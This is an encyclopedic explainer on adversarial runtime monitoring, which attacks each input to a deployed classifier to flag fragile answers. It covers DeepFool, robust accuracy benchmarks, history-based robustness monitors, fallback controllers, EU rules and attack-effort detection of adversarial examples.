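# Adversarial runtime monitoring: testing a deployed machine-learning model with inputs generated while it runs

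## What is adversarial runtime monitoring?

Adversarial runtime monitoring is a way of checking a machine-learning model's answers while the model is in use. For each input, a separate component, the adversarial runtime monitor, makes altered copies designed to change the model's answer and runs the model on them. If a very small alteration is enough to change the answer, the monitor treats the answer as unreliable and holds it back. If the monitor finds no such alteration, it lets the answer through.

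In software engineering, a runtime monitor is a component that watches a running system and raises an alarm when a stated condition fails. *Safe AI* (2022) gives a typical condition, which is that an autonomous system must perform a certain action within a set number of seconds of a certain event. A monitor can check that condition just by observing the system and keeping time. An adversarial runtime monitor also generates its own inputs and checks that the model's answer stays the same on them.

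A model is checked while it runs because good results before release do not always last. Developers test a model on examples whose right answers they know. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, describes deployment as the stage when the model makes predictions on new, unlabelled data, so nobody has right answers to compare those predictions with. *Runtime Verification for Deep Learning Systems*, by Torpmann-Hagen, Riegler and colleagues, notes that deep learning systems often fall short in deployment after excellent initial tests, and attributes this partly to shifts in the input data.

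### The monitoring loop

The deployed model whose answers the monitor checks is the monitored model. For every input the cycle is the same:

1. An input arrives, say a camera image, and the monitored model answers it: "stop sign".
2. The monitor generates one or more probes. A probe is an input made from the one the system received, close to it by some agreed measure, and chosen to make the model answer differently.
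3. The monitored model answers the probes.
4. The monitor compares these answers with the original one.
5. If they all agree, the monitor accepts the original answer and the system acts on it. If any probe has changed the answer, the monitor flags the input, and the system turns to its fallback.

The designers choose the fallback for flagged inputs. A simpler controller may take over, a person may decide, or the system may give no answer.

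In practice the middle steps overlap, because the model's response to one probe helps the monitor choose the next. The monitor usually has an advantage over an outsider because it belongs to the same system as the model, so it can use the model's internal parameters to calculate which change to the input would weaken the current answer fastest. An outsider may have only what NIST calls query access, the ability to submit inputs and read the predictions. Each probe requires another run of the model, and the system must finish all of them before it returns an answer, so even an answer that was right from the start is delayed.

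### Basic definitions

A classifier is a model that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes. It commonly computes a score for each class and picks the class with the highest score. The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which the two highest scores tie, and moving an input across it changes the classifier's answer.

A norm is a measure of size, which is needed to say whether a change is "small". An image is a list of pixel values, so a change to an image is also a list of numbers. The Euclidean norm squares these numbers, adds them up and takes the square root, as with ordinary distance. The maximum norm takes the largest of them, ignoring sign, so a change of size 0.01 in that norm may alter every pixel by up to 0.01. The radius, written ε, is the size of the largest change that a check considers, measured in a chosen norm.

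An adversarial example is an input changed slightly, within the radius, so that the model's answer changes. *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) shows a photograph that a network classified as a whale and, after a small computed change, as a turtle. An attack is a procedure that searches for an adversarial example. The word "attack" comes from security research, where the person searching wants the model to fail. An adversarial runtime monitor runs the attack itself as a test, and the input it attacks may come from a user who means no harm.

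A model is locally robust at an input if no change within the radius alters its answer to that input. Closely related is the decision boundary distance, which is the size of the smallest change that alters the answer. Writing k(x) for the model's answer to the input x, and r for a change to it, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues define this distance as

Δ(x) = min ‖r‖ subject to k(x + r) ≠ k(x).

The model is then locally robust at x when Δ(x) is larger than ε, and not when Δ(x) is smaller. *Revisiting DeepFool* (2023) explains that, for the Euclidean norm, the smallest change that alters the model's answer meets the decision boundary at a right angle, and its length is the distance from the input to the boundary.

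Definitions of "adversarial example" differ on whether the model's answer must be compared with the true class, and this affects whether a monitor can use them. NIST defines an adversarial example as a modified sample that "induces misclassification or misbehavior", and misclassification means disagreement with the true class. A monitor cannot test for that because the true class is unknown at run time. The definition in *DeepFool* requires only that the modification change the model's answer, which a monitor can check. Under this definition, even a probe that changes a wrong answer to the right one counts as an adversarial example.

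### An example worked by hand

A simple classifier might receive two numbers, a and b, compute the score 3a + 4b − 5, and answer "positive" or "negative" according to the sign. Its decision boundary is the straight line 3a + 4b = 5. For a linear classifier like this one, the distance from an input to the boundary can be calculated without a search. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues show that it is the absolute value of the score divided by the Euclidean length of the weight vector. The weights here are 3 and 4, so the length is √(9 + 16) = 5.

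At the point (3, 1) the score is 9 + 4 − 5 = 8, so the distance is 8/5 = 1.6. At (1, 1) the score is 3 + 4 − 5 = 2, so the distance is 2/5 = 0.4. If the monitor uses a radius of 0.5, the model is locally robust at the first point but not at the second.

The monitor can get the same results with one probe per point. The score falls fastest when the point moves in the direction opposite the weight vector, dropping by 5 per unit of distance. A move of 0.5 in that direction therefore lowers the score by 2.5, which is the most any move of that size can lower it.

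| Input | Score | Distance to boundary | Worst probe at radius 0.5 | Score of probe | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 1) | 8 | 1.6 | (2.7, 0.6) | 5.5 | accept |
| (1, 1) | 2 | 0.4 | (0.7, 0.6) | −0.5 | flag |

The monitor needed the classifier, the input, a norm and a radius, but not the true label. If the point (3, 1) belonged to the negative class, every figure in its row would be the same and the monitor would still accept the classifier's answer.

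The choice of norm can change the monitor's decision. In the maximum norm, both coordinates may move by the full amount at once, so the distance is the score divided by 3 + 4 = 7. This gives about 1.14 for the first point and 0.29 for the second, (1, 1). With a radius of 0.35, a monitor using the Euclidean norm accepts (1, 1), while one using the maximum norm flags it.

A deep neural network has a curved boundary, and no such formula gives the distance. DeepFool, an attack proposed by Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, applies the linear formula repeatedly. At each step, it replaces the network's scores with their best linear approximation at the current point and moves to where that approximation puts the nearest boundary. It stops when the network's answer changes. Because the steps often end exactly on the boundary, DeepFool finally lengthens the total change by 2% to cross it. The method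 is greedy because each step takes the shortest path to the boundary as estimated from the current point, and its inventors warn that it may not find the smallest change. *Revisiting DeepFool* confirms this with measurements showing that the changes DeepFool finds do not generally meet the boundary at a right angle, as the smallest change would. DeepFool can therefore report a size larger than the true distance.

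Their measurements also illustrate why it is hard to pick a radius, since one that suits one model may make the monitor useless on another. For a small network reading handwritten digits, the average change that DeepFool needed was 20% of the image's own norm. For GoogLeNet, a much larger network that classified photographs, it was 0.19%. The size of a change cannot be negative, so at most half of the photographs can have needed more than twice the average. A monitor running DeepFool on GoogLeNet with a radius of 0.4% would therefore have flagged more than half of them. GoogLeNet's error rate was 31.3%, so at least a fifth of all the photographs would have been flagged although the network had classified them correctly.

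### Where the name comes from

The phrase "adversarial runtime monitor" appears in *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021), a white paper on safety certification, the process of showing that a system such as an aircraft or a train is safe enough to operate. The working group that wrote it was part of the French-Canadian research programme DEEL and had members from Airbus, Renault, Thales, the railway company SNCF and others. Much of the white paper deals with how difficult it is to establish at design time that a learned component will behave as intended. Section 4.3.2 proposes surrounding the unsafe component with monitors and controllers that act as safety nets during operation. One example is a decision block that detects an error in a neural controller and switches to a less capable controller with higher assurance.

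The section's last paragraph is a single sentence about ongoing work on an adversarial runtime monitor, which is "based on the generation of adversaries at runtime" and is meant to assess whether the system can give a correct answer. The "adversaries" are inputs the monitor generates itself. Delseny and colleagues give no algorithm, experiment or threshold. They count adversarial inputs among the faults a system may meet in operation, but leave cybersecurity out of their scope.

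The white paper cites two works for this idea, and neither generates adversarial examples at run time. In *Controlling Over-Generalization and Its Effect on Adversarial Examples Generation and Detection*, Abbasi, Rajabi and colleagues (2018) give an image classifier an extra class, called the dustbin, for images that belong to none of the classes it knows. An ordinary classifier has to assign such images to one of its known classes, and it often does so with high confidence. Abbasi and colleagues train the dustbin class on two easily obtained kinds of examples. The first is an existing collection of unrelated images, selected because an ordinary network's misclassifications of them are spread evenly across all its classes. The second is a set of blends, each an equal mixture of two training images from different classes, meant to fill the region around the decision boundary.

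Once trained, the network rejects an input by assigning it to the "dustbin" class. It does this in one run, with no probes and no comparison of answers. Abbasi and colleagues use five attacks, including DeepFool, but only in the laboratory, to measure how well the trained network handles them. They report that it sends many adversarial examples to the dustbin without having trained on any. They also find that an attack aimed directly at the new network often enters the dustbin region before it reaches another class. Their method trains a classifier to reject inputs, and adding a monitor of the kind described above is optional.

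The second cited work, *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns* (Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka, 2018), describes a runtime monitor, but that monitor compares the network's internal activity with patterns stored from training and never alters the input.

The citations may be misnumbered. One paragraph earlier, Delseny and colleagues use the same two reference numbers for different claims, the first for a technique that measures how far operational data have drifted from the training data, and the second for storing neuron activation patterns. The second reference matches its earlier claim exactly, but the first matches poorly because the dustbin network does not measure drift. It is unknown which works the white paper's contributors meant to cite for the adversarial monitor, so the name has no known founding method. Most of the relevant research appears under other names, in work on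 detecting adversarial examples, proving robustness and testing software after release.

### An older root in software testing

Software engineers were running tests inside live programs well before the white paper. In 2009, *Quality Assurance of Software Applications using the In Vivo Testing Approach*, by Murphy, Kaiser and colleagues, described a method that keeps testing a program after its release, in whatever state it has reached through use. When the program calls a chosen function, their framework, Invite, starts a test with a preset probability. It copies the running process, runs the test in the copy and logs the result. The original process continues meanwhile, and the user doesn't see the test. Murphy and colleagues contrast this method with passive monitoring because it actively exercises the program.

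Testing in the live state can catch defects that a laboratory test misses, as one of Murphy and colleagues' cases shows. Under certain configurations of OSCache, a library that stores web content for reuse, the function for removing an entry could not delete the file from disk when the cache was full. A laboratory test that starts with an empty cache passes, but a test that adds an entry to the live cache, removes it and then looks for it will fail once the cache has filled up. Invite exposed three known OSCache defects in less than two hours. They ran this trial on their own machines, with a program that added, fetched and removed items at random, so it shows that the technique works but is weaker evidence of how often it would find defects in real use.

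A test of this kind still needs a statement of what should happen, and for a learned model there is usually none, because nobody knows the right output for a new input. Testers say such a program lacks a test oracle. Murphy and Kaiser (2008), in *Using Runtime Testing to Detect Defects in Applications without Test Oracles*, had already proposed using rules about how the output should respond when the input changes in a known way. Suppose an intrusion detector judges network traffic by how often each byte value occurs in a message. Nobody may know whether a given message should raise an alarm, but shuffling its bytes must not change the verdict. If it does, the program has a defect. Murphy and Kaiser also measured how much running tests slows a live program. On a four-core computer, a 5% slowdown allowed almost 700,000 tests a day, although the program under test was a numerical benchmark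 and the tests ran on a separate core.

This led to metamorphic runtime checking, which Murphy and Kaiser's *Metamorphic Runtime Checking of Non-Testable Programs* applied to individual functions inside a running program. For a function that computes a standard deviation, one rule to check is that doubling every input number doubles the result. Murphy and Kaiser note that a result that breaks the rule proves a defect, but one that follows it may still be wrong, since both outputs could be incorrect. The later *Metamorphic Runtime Checking of Applications without Test Oracles* (Murphy, Kaiser and colleagues, 2014) sets out the procedure: intercept the call, open an isolated copy of the program, transform the input, run the function again, compare the outputs and record the result. Testing in operation has since become its own field, and Bertolino, Braione and colleagues (2021) surveyed 79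 papers on it.

That procedure is nearly the same as the monitoring loop, but the metamorphic tester fixes the transformation in advance, while an adversarial monitor searches for the small change that does the most damage. The tester logs its result for developers to read later. The user already has the answer by then, so the test can run in parallel with little disruption, whereas an adversarial monitor has to finish before the system acts.

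A shuffled message that changes the intrusion detector's verdict reveals a bug, but an input flagged by the monitor may not. In the worked example, the classifier may be working exactly as its designers intended even though the monitor flags the point (1, 1), because any classifier that gives more than one answer has a boundary, and some inputs will fall close to it.

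## How does it differ from robustness testing before deployment?

Before releasing a model, developers can run the same attacks that an adversarial runtime monitor runs later. They attack every example in a labelled test set, keeping each change within a fixed radius, and measure the share the model still answers correctly. This share, called robust accuracy, helps them choose between models or decide whether one is ready for use, whereas the monitor's result concerns a single answer.

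| | Robustness test before deployment | Adversarial runtime monitor |
|---|---|---|
| What it attacks | a sample that developers chose in advance | each input the system receives |
| Right answers | known | unknown |
| Result | one percentage for the model | accept or flag, for one answer |
| Time available | hours or days for the whole sample | until the system has to act |
| Response to a bad result | developers retrain the model or hold it back | the system turns to its fallback |

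Testers can save time by using a sample of the test data, but a monitor can't sample its inputs, because any input it skips goes unchecked. Making one adversarial example takes dozens of forward and backward passes through the network, according to *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026). Its experiments used only a quarter of the test images to save computing power. The scores were about half a percentage point above the published ones, which is close enough for comparing models.

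### Robust accuracy and its present level

RobustBench is a public ranking of image classifiers by robust accuracy. One of its tables uses CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes such as ships and frogs. An attack may change every colour value in a photograph by up to 8 steps on a scale from 0 to 255, which is a radius of 8/255 in the maximum norm. RobustBench tests each model with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks.

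The leading model answers 93.68% of the unaltered photographs correctly, and 73.71% under attack. It dates from 2024, but *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reports nothing newer in the ranking, so this is still the current level. A 2018 entry, *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, scores 44.04% under attack. A network with no training against attacks answers 94.78% of the unaltered photographs correctly, and 0% under attack. A monitor running AutoAttack on that network at this radius would flag almost every correct answer.

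These scores are upper limits, since a better attack can lower them. Bunzel names a different model, MeanSparse, as the most robust, with 75.28% against AutoAttack. RobustBench ranks it second because another attack lowered its score to 73.10%. A 2021 entry fell from 71.28% to 64.20% when testers added adversarial examples made for the network it was based on.

The score also depends heavily on the task, the norm and the radius. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, the best model reaches 42.66% at the same radius. Bunzel gives 62.12% for ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs, at half the radius. The best CIFAR-10 score rises to 87.28% when the limit is a Euclidean distance of 0.5. Both of Bunzel's figures come from AutoAttack alone, so they too could fall.

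Training a model to resist attacks usually makes it less accurate on ordinary inputs. Bunzel compared 30 robust ImageNet models with ordinary models of the same architecture and found the robust ones 8.5 percentage points less accurate on average. A monitor leaves the model unchanged, but it delays answers and withholds some. The two methods work together, though, because a monitor is of little use if its tests can change every answer the model gives.

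### Why an average cannot pick out the fragile answers

Suppose a model classifies 90% of unaltered test images correctly and has a robust accuracy of 70%. Of every 100 test images, it gets 70 right even under attack, 20 right but with answers that an attack can change, and 10 wrong even without an attack. When a new image arrives after deployment, the model returns a class label in all three cases, and the system can't tell from the 70% figure which case applies. The developers know for which test images an attack could change the model's answer, but those results don't cover the new image.

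Robust accuracy can understate the share of answers that are stable, because it counts the 10 wrong answers as failures even if no attack could change them. The model may therefore be locally robust on anywhere from 70 to 80 of the 100 images, even if the attack finds every answer that can be changed. Two models that both score 70% may also be fragile on different images. The two sets of 70 images they pass may have as few as 40 in common.

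An average can also hide a weak spot. Suppose a test set has 800 daytime and 200 night-time images, and the model's robust accuracy is 80% by day and 30% by night. The model classifies 640 + 60 = 700 of the 1,000 images correctly under attack, so its overall robust accuracy is 70%. If half the images in service come from night driving, its robust accuracy in service is only 55%. The operators can't measure that drop as it happens, because they would need labelled images.

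### When conditions change

*Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2025) reviews 136 studies and industry publications on the problems that arise after release. It distinguishes data drift from concept drift. Data drift is a change in the kind of inputs a model receives, such as the shift from day to night, while concept drift is a change in the relation between inputs and correct answers.

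A monitor is more useful than an old test result when data drifts, because it attacks the inputs the model now receives. In the example above, it would flag a larger share of the night-time images, and operators could notice the rise without any labels. But a monitor can miss concept drift, because it compares the model's answers only with one another. If a recession changes which borrowers repay their loans, a lending model may keep giving its old answers to the same kinds of applicants, and those answers would be as stable as before.

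Even when a model performs as it did in testing, the danger depends on where people use it. Delseny and colleagues give the example of a model that misses one obstacle in a thousand. In a city, where it might meet an obstacle every minute, it would fail about once every 17 hours. On a country road with one obstacle an hour, it would fail about once every thousand hours. Assessing the danger therefore requires both a test score and an estimate of how often the system will face the task.

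### Monitors that generate nothing

In the basic design that Naveed and colleagues describe, a monitor collects a model's inputs and predictions and calculates statistics from them. Such a monitor is passive, meaning it generates no inputs of its own. Because correct answers are often unavailable at run time, it may use a shift in the inputs or predictions as a sign that accuracy has fallen.

Other passive monitors judge one input at a time. An out-of-distribution detector raises an alarm when an input looks unlike the training data. The neuron-activation monitor of Cheng and colleagues, described above, does so when the network's internal activity matches no stored pattern. In 2021, Delseny and colleagues considered both techniques unfinished research with no guarantee of reliability.

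An out-of-distribution detector and an adversarial monitor can disagree about the same input. Suppose a road-sign classifier receives a picture of a dog. The classifier has to name some sign, and if the picture lies far from any decision boundary, the adversarial monitor accepts the answer. The detector has a good chance of flagging the picture because the training data contained no dogs. With a worn speed-limit sign that could read 30 or 80, the detector may accept the image as an ordinary sign, while the adversarial monitor flags it because a slight change turns one number into the other.

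### Searching the history for a conflicting pair

Gupta, Henzinger and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Robustness and Individual Fairness*, built a passive monitor that is closer to the adversarial kind. It looks for two similar inputs with different answers, but takes both from the inputs the model has actually received. For two inputs x and x′ with answers D(x) and D(x′), the condition is:

if d(x, x′) ≤ ε, then D(x) and D(x′) differ by at most δ.

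Here d is the distance between the inputs, and ε is the radius. For a classifier, the condition normally means that two inputs within ε of each other must get the same class. A model is locally robust at an input x if it meets the condition for x and every possible x′. An adversarial monitor tests this local robustness. Gupta and colleagues require the condition only for pairs of inputs that have both occurred.

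Their monitor works as follows:

1. It stores every input together with the model's answer.
2. When a new input arrives, it finds all the stored inputs within the radius.
3. It discards those that received the same answer, or one close enough.
4. If any remain, it raises an alarm and lists them, so that a person can examine the conflict.

Suppose a lending model receives two numbers for each applicant, and the radius is 0.1 in the maximum norm. The model has approved Ana at (0.30, 0.70) and refused Ben at (0.62, 0.60) and Carla at (0.35, 0.20). It now refuses a new applicant at (0.34, 0.66). Only Ana is within 0.1 of the new applicant on both numbers, since Ben is too far away on the first and Carla on the second. The model approved Ana, so the monitor raises an alarm and identifies her as the conflicting case.

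The maximum norm treats each number in an input separately, so several processors can search different parts of the input at the same time and keep only the matches that all of them found. The simplest search compares the new input with every stored one, so it slows down as the history grows. Gupta and colleagues also tried indexes, which let the search skip distant regions. Rebuilding an index after every input would take too long, so the monitor puts recent inputs on a short list, searches that list in full, and rebuilds the index only when the list reaches a set length.

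Gupta and colleagues tested the monitor on adversarial examples using a strong and a weak model from RobustBench for each of three image sets. They gave the models streams of images, some of which had been attacked. On CIFAR-10, the monitor reported violations at a rate of 0.948 for the weak model, the ordinary network described earlier, and 0.196 for the strong one, the current leader. The rates on ImageNet were 0.767 and 0.186. On CIFAR-100 they were much closer, at 0.344 and 0.316, probably because the weaker model there had also been trained to resist attacks. The paper labels these rates as percentages, but they must be fractions. RobustBench's figures show that attacks overturn correct answers on about 95% of photographs for the ordinary network and 20% for the leader, which almost exactly match the monitor's CIFAR-10 rates.

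The CIFAR-10 stream held 20,000 images, twice as many as the test set, so each photograph probably appeared once unaltered and once attacked. The experiment shows that the monitor detects a conflict when it receives both versions of a photograph, but not how often it would receive both in deployment.

The fairness experiments are better evidence on that point, because they used records of people that nobody had altered to cause an error. One data set, COMPAS, contains about 6,200 records of criminal defendants with 18 features each. For one model, 55.4% of the inputs conflicted with an earlier input, compared with 40.6% for a version trained to be fairer. On Adult, a set of 48,800 census records, fairness training cut the rate from 23.2% to 2.5%. Similar people are easy to find in data like these, so a history search has many records to compare. By contrast, two unrelated photographs are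 very unlikely to match to within 8/255 at every pixel.

To get around this, Gupta and colleagues also compared images by content, using a separate model that turns each image into 384 numbers. When they blurred or otherwise corrupted the images, the monitor in most cases found fewer violations as the corruption got worse. They suspect this is because a badly corrupted image no longer counts as similar to its original. The monitor may therefore report fewer violations as images become harder to classify.

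The simple search took 3.71 milliseconds for each CIFAR-10 image. For ImageNet, whose images contain about 150,000 numbers each, it took 0.26 seconds and 64 gigabytes of memory, even with a stream of only 10,000 images. One of the indexes increased the time to 7.73 seconds. The search never runs the monitored model again, so a larger model doesn't slow it down. An adversarial monitor needs no history but has to run the model for every probe.

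The history search's main weakness is that it uses only inputs that have occurred. The classifier in the opening example labels (1, 1) "positive" and (0.7, 0.6) "negative". An adversarial monitor with a radius of 0.5 generates the second point and flags the first. The history monitor flags nothing until real inputs have arrived on both sides of the boundary, and by then the system has already acted on the earlier label. It also misses an adversarial example if the original input never passes through the system, and an attacker has no reason to send the original.

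Gupta and colleagues acknowledge this limit. They prove that a conflicting pair is enough to show the model isn't robust everywhere, but the absence of conflicts in its history doesn't prove that it is robust. They also see an advantage in using only real inputs, because a weak spot that no input ever reaches does no harm. An adversarial monitor would flag (1, 1) even if nothing like (0.7, 0.6) ever arrived. Which monitor is preferable depends on whether missing a fragile answer does more harm than raising a needless alarm.

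### Assurance before and during use

Engineers call the evidence they gather before release design-time assurance, and the protection they build into the running system runtime assurance. Design-time assurance is hard to complete for a learned model. One method uses a standard theorem that limits how far a classifier's error rate on new examples can exceed its rate on the training examples. Delseny and colleagues estimate that keeping this gap to about 0.00001 for a deep network would take at least 10¹⁵ training examples. They call the method correct in theory but unworkable in practice, though they note that tighter limits exist for some cases.

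A system's operating conditions can be divided into a series of zones. In the first, the model works as intended, and in the second, it still works because it is robust. In the third, the model fails, but other parts of the system keep the failure from doing harm. Robustness tests help engineers judge how far the second zone extends, while a runtime monitor and its fallback are meant to provide the third.

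Another common protection is to have three components do the same job and take a majority vote. This helps only if they don't all fail together, and Delseny and colleagues note that such independence is hard to demonstrate for learned models. An adversarial monitor offers even less independence, because it probes the same model that gave the original answer.

### Switching to a simpler controller

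A flag is useful only if the system can respond to it safely. For control tasks, engineers often use the Simplex architecture, in which a decision block switches from a capable controller to a simpler one with higher assurance.

In the usual form of Simplex, the decision block monitors the machine's state, such as its speed and position, and switches to the simple controller while that controller can still bring the machine back to safety. An adversarial monitor would also trigger the switch when the model's answer is fragile. The attack takes up some of the time available for switching, so designers must set the switching point earlier. If the monitor flags many inputs, the simple controller will take over often and the machine will perform less well.

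Simplex is harder to apply to perception. Engineers can write a simple program that keeps an aircraft level, but Delseny and colleagues point out that machine learning is generally used for tasks where no other technique performs as well. No simple program can take over recognising pedestrians, for example. The fallback for a doubtful camera image may therefore have to be a cautious action, such as slowing down. The system also needs a rule for returning to normal operation, and Delseny and colleagues list recovery among the unsolved problems.

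### Handing over to a person

People need time to take over from an automated system. Under United Nations Regulation No. 157, on automated lane keeping in cars, a driver normally has at least ten seconds to respond before the car begins its own manoeuvre to reduce the risk. At 100 kilometres an hour, a car travels about 280 metres in that time. A driver therefore can't correct for one misread image of an obstacle close ahead in time, and an automatic safeguard has to keep the car safe until the driver takes over.

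The number of handover requests also matters. If a camera delivers 30 images a second and the monitor flags 1% of them, it produces 18 flags a minute. Designers could require several flags in a row before the system alerts the driver, but the warning would come later. Handover is more practical where an answer can wait, as with a medical scan or a loan application, if there are enough people to review the flagged cases.

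### What European rules require

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published the second issue of its concept paper on machine learning in March 2024. EASA expects a company seeking approval to verify through testing that the trained model is stable and remains robust in adverse conditions. In operation, the system should monitor whether its inputs stay within the conditions it was designed for, which a passive monitor can do. The concept paper is guidance, so it has no date from which it becomes binding. In November 2025, EASA proposed more formal specifications for trustworthy AI.

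Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity and maintain it throughout their life. Under the article, backup or fail-safe plans may help to achieve robustness. Providers must also, where appropriate, take measures to prevent, detect and respond to attacks, including adversarial examples. An adversarial runtime monitor could be one of those measures, but the article doesn't prescribe any particular technique or set a minimum robust accuracy. Other articles require tests before a system goes on the market and the collection of performance data afterwards.

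These duties don't yet apply. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (*The National Law Review*, July 2026) reports that an amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The earlier date is for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as hiring and credit scoring, and the later one is for AI in products already subject to EU safety law. Aviation is a special case because the Act's requirements apply to aircraft mainly through aviation law. The European Commission must take those requirements into account when it adopts aviation rules on AI safety components.

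## How can attacking an input show whether the answer to it is reliable?

Attacking an input shows how easily the model's answer changes, which can take anywhere from one small step to hundreds. Researchers have turned this effort into a score, mainly to detect inputs that someone has already tampered with. An attacker who wants to alter an image as little as possible usually stops just past the decision boundary, so a monitor that attacks the altered image can push it back across with very little effort.

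### One step or many

The simplest attack that uses a model's internal parameters takes a single step. It relies on the loss, written J(x, c), a number that grows as the model's scores for the input x fit the class c less well. The one-step attack, called the fast gradient sign method, computes

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ(x, c)).

The gradient ∇ₓJ gives the rate at which the loss changes as each number in the input increases. The attack keeps only the sign of each rate, so nearly every number moves by the full radius ε in whichever direction raises the loss. An outside attacker would use the true class for c, but a monitor doesn't have it, so it uses the class the model has just predicted.

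The iterated version, called the basic iterative method, takes many small steps of size α:

xᵢ₊₁ = clip(xᵢ + α · sign(∇ₓJ(xᵢ, c))), starting from x₀ = x.

The clip operation returns any number that has moved more than ε from its original value to that limit. Because the attack recalculates the gradient at every step, it can follow a curved boundary better than a single-step attack can. If the monitor checks the model's answer after each step, it can record K, the number of steps taken when the answer first changes.

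K is a proxy for the distance to the decision boundary. No number in the input moves by more than α in one step, so the K steps that change the answer move the input by at most Kα in the maximum norm, and the boundary can't be further away than that. In the linear classifier from the opening example, whose score is 3a + 4b − 5, each step lowers both coordinates by α and the score by 7α. With α = 0.05, the score falls by 0.35 a step. The answer at (1, 1), where the score is 2, changes on the sixth step, and the answer at (3, 1), where it is 8, changes on the 23rd. The values of Kα are 0.30 and 1.15, and the true distances are about 0.29 and 1.14.

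For a deep network, Kα, like DeepFool's result, can be well above the true distance. The count also depends on the step size, so 20 steps on one model may not be comparable to 20 steps on another. The radius must also be large enough for the attack to reach the boundary. With ε = 0.5, the clip would stop the attack on (3, 1) too early, and the monitor would have no count to record.

### Why adversarial examples are easy to attack

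The detector in *Attack as Defense* (Zhao, Chen et al., 2021) uses this count. The paper gives two reasons why the count should separate adversarial examples from ordinary inputs. First, training repeatedly lowers the loss on ordinary examples, which tends to move the decision boundary away from them and from similar new inputs. Second, attackers try to make changes too small to notice, and a small change seldom moves an image far past the boundary into the wrong class.

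To test this, they first estimated boundary distances without running an attack. They used the CLEVER score, which samples the model's gradients around an input to estimate the smallest change that could alter the answer. They scored the first 100 test images from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and the first 100 from CIFAR-10, along with adversarial examples that four attacks made from these images.

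| Images | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3.56 | 0.39 |
| One-step attack | 0.11 | 0.27 |
| Iterated attack | 0.026 | 0.033 |
| Saliency-map attack | 0.055 | 0.013 |
| Carlini–Wagner attack | 0.0004 | 0.0005 |

The saliency-map attack changes a few influential pixels, and the Carlini–Wagner attack searches for the smallest change that alters the model's answer. On MNIST, ordinary digits scored at least 32 times as high as any of the adversarial groups. On CIFAR-10, ordinary images scored only 1.4 times as high as the adversarial examples from the one-step attack, and the two confidence intervals overlap widely.

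The one-step attack is probably the exception because it always uses the whole radius and so can land well past the boundary, whereas the iterated attack can stop soon after crossing it. On CIFAR-10, the one-step examples scored about eight times as high as the iterated ones.

CLEVER is too slow for a monitor. On a single GTX 1080 graphics card, one score took about 450 seconds for an MNIST image and 1,150 seconds for a CIFAR-10 image. Estimating the distance to one chosen class cut these times to 50 and 128 seconds, still far too long for most systems. Zhao and colleagues therefore measured the effort an ordinary attack takes. In their test of 200 images, those with higher CLEVER scores generally took longer to attack.

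A short derivation in Morimoto, Morita and Ono (2026), *Rectifying Adversarial Examples Using Their Vulnerabilities*, shows why so little effort is enough. Suppose δ is the smallest change that moves an image x into a wrong class. The adversarial example x + δ then lies right beside the boundary, so undoing a tiny fraction μ of the change restores the original answer:

k(x + (1 − μ)δ) = k(x).

The monitor has access to neither x nor δ, so it has to use the gradient to find the direction back towards x. If only two classes compete near the boundary and the model is close to linear there, this is the direction that most weakens the wrong answer. The move needed has length μ‖δ‖, which is close to zero. Real boundaries are less simple, and the argument weakens when a third class is nearby or the attacker has pushed the input far past the boundary.

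Their measurements fit the derivation. On CIFAR-10, the iterated attack moved ordinary photographs an average Euclidean distance of 0.270 to change their labels. It moved the resulting adversarial examples an average of only 0.0008 to change their labels again. On ImageNet, the two figures were 0.235 and 0.0010.

A large change doesn't necessarily take an image deep into the wrong class, either. HopSkipJump, an attack that uses only the model's output labels, altered ImageNet photographs by an average of 23, about a hundred times as much as the iterated attack. Yet the labels of its examples still changed back after a move of about 0.0001. HopSkipJump uses binary search to find the boundary between classes, so its examples end up close to that boundary even when they are far from the original photograph.

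### Choosing an attack to measure with

An attack that fools models well may still be poor at measuring them. Zhao and colleagues ran eight attacks on 1,000 MNIST images and their adversarial versions and compared how long each attack took on the two groups. The one-step attack took about as long on both groups because it does the same amount of computation for every input. The Carlini–Wagner attack gave unstable results because it keeps searching for a smaller change after its first success and may stop when progress stalls. A local-search attack often failed altogether. An older optimisation attack separated the two groups but was slow.

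They kept four attacks: the iterated attack in the maximum norm, the same attack in the Euclidean norm, the saliency-map attack and a boundary attack. The first three need gradients, but the boundary attack needs only the model's labels, so it suits a monitor without access to the model's parameters. The four also measure the size of a change to the input differently, and an example that looks ordinary in one norm may look unusual in another.

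Zhao and colleagues count steps because running times vary with whatever else the computer is doing. The attack must stop as soon as the answer changes, but according to *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (2025), the usual versions of this attack in three popular software libraries never check for success along the way, so they always perform every step. A monitor using them unchanged would get the same count for every input.

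In the same paper, successful attacks often needed fewer than ten steps, but some images needed thousands. Its method stops when it detects that further steps will never change the answer, which often cut the number of steps by a factor of ten on several ImageNet models. This would help a monitor most with stable inputs, which need the most steps.

When an attack reaches its step limit without success, the number of steps it would have needed is unknown. *Breaking the Illusion* (2025) used attack effort to compare defences in laboratory tests on models that represent images and text in a shared form. Against a defence that first reconstructs each image, most attacks ran to the limit of 3,000 steps, and the paper recorded their counts as 3,000. Averaging these counts understates the effort needed. A monitor can still use them if it only checks whether the count exceeds a threshold below the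 limit.

### Setting the threshold

Zhao and colleagues propose two ways to decide which counts are suspicious. The simpler one needs only ordinary inputs. The developers attack 1,000 of them and calculate the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the counts. For each new input, the monitor calculates

z = (K − μ) / σ

and flags the input if z is below a threshold h. If the counts follow a bell curve, h = −1.28 flags 10% of ordinary inputs. When they don't, a standard mathematical transformation can bring them closer to one. With a mean of 60 steps and a standard deviation of 20, for example, the threshold is 60 − 1.28 × 20 = 34.4, so the monitor flags any input whose answer changes within 34 steps.

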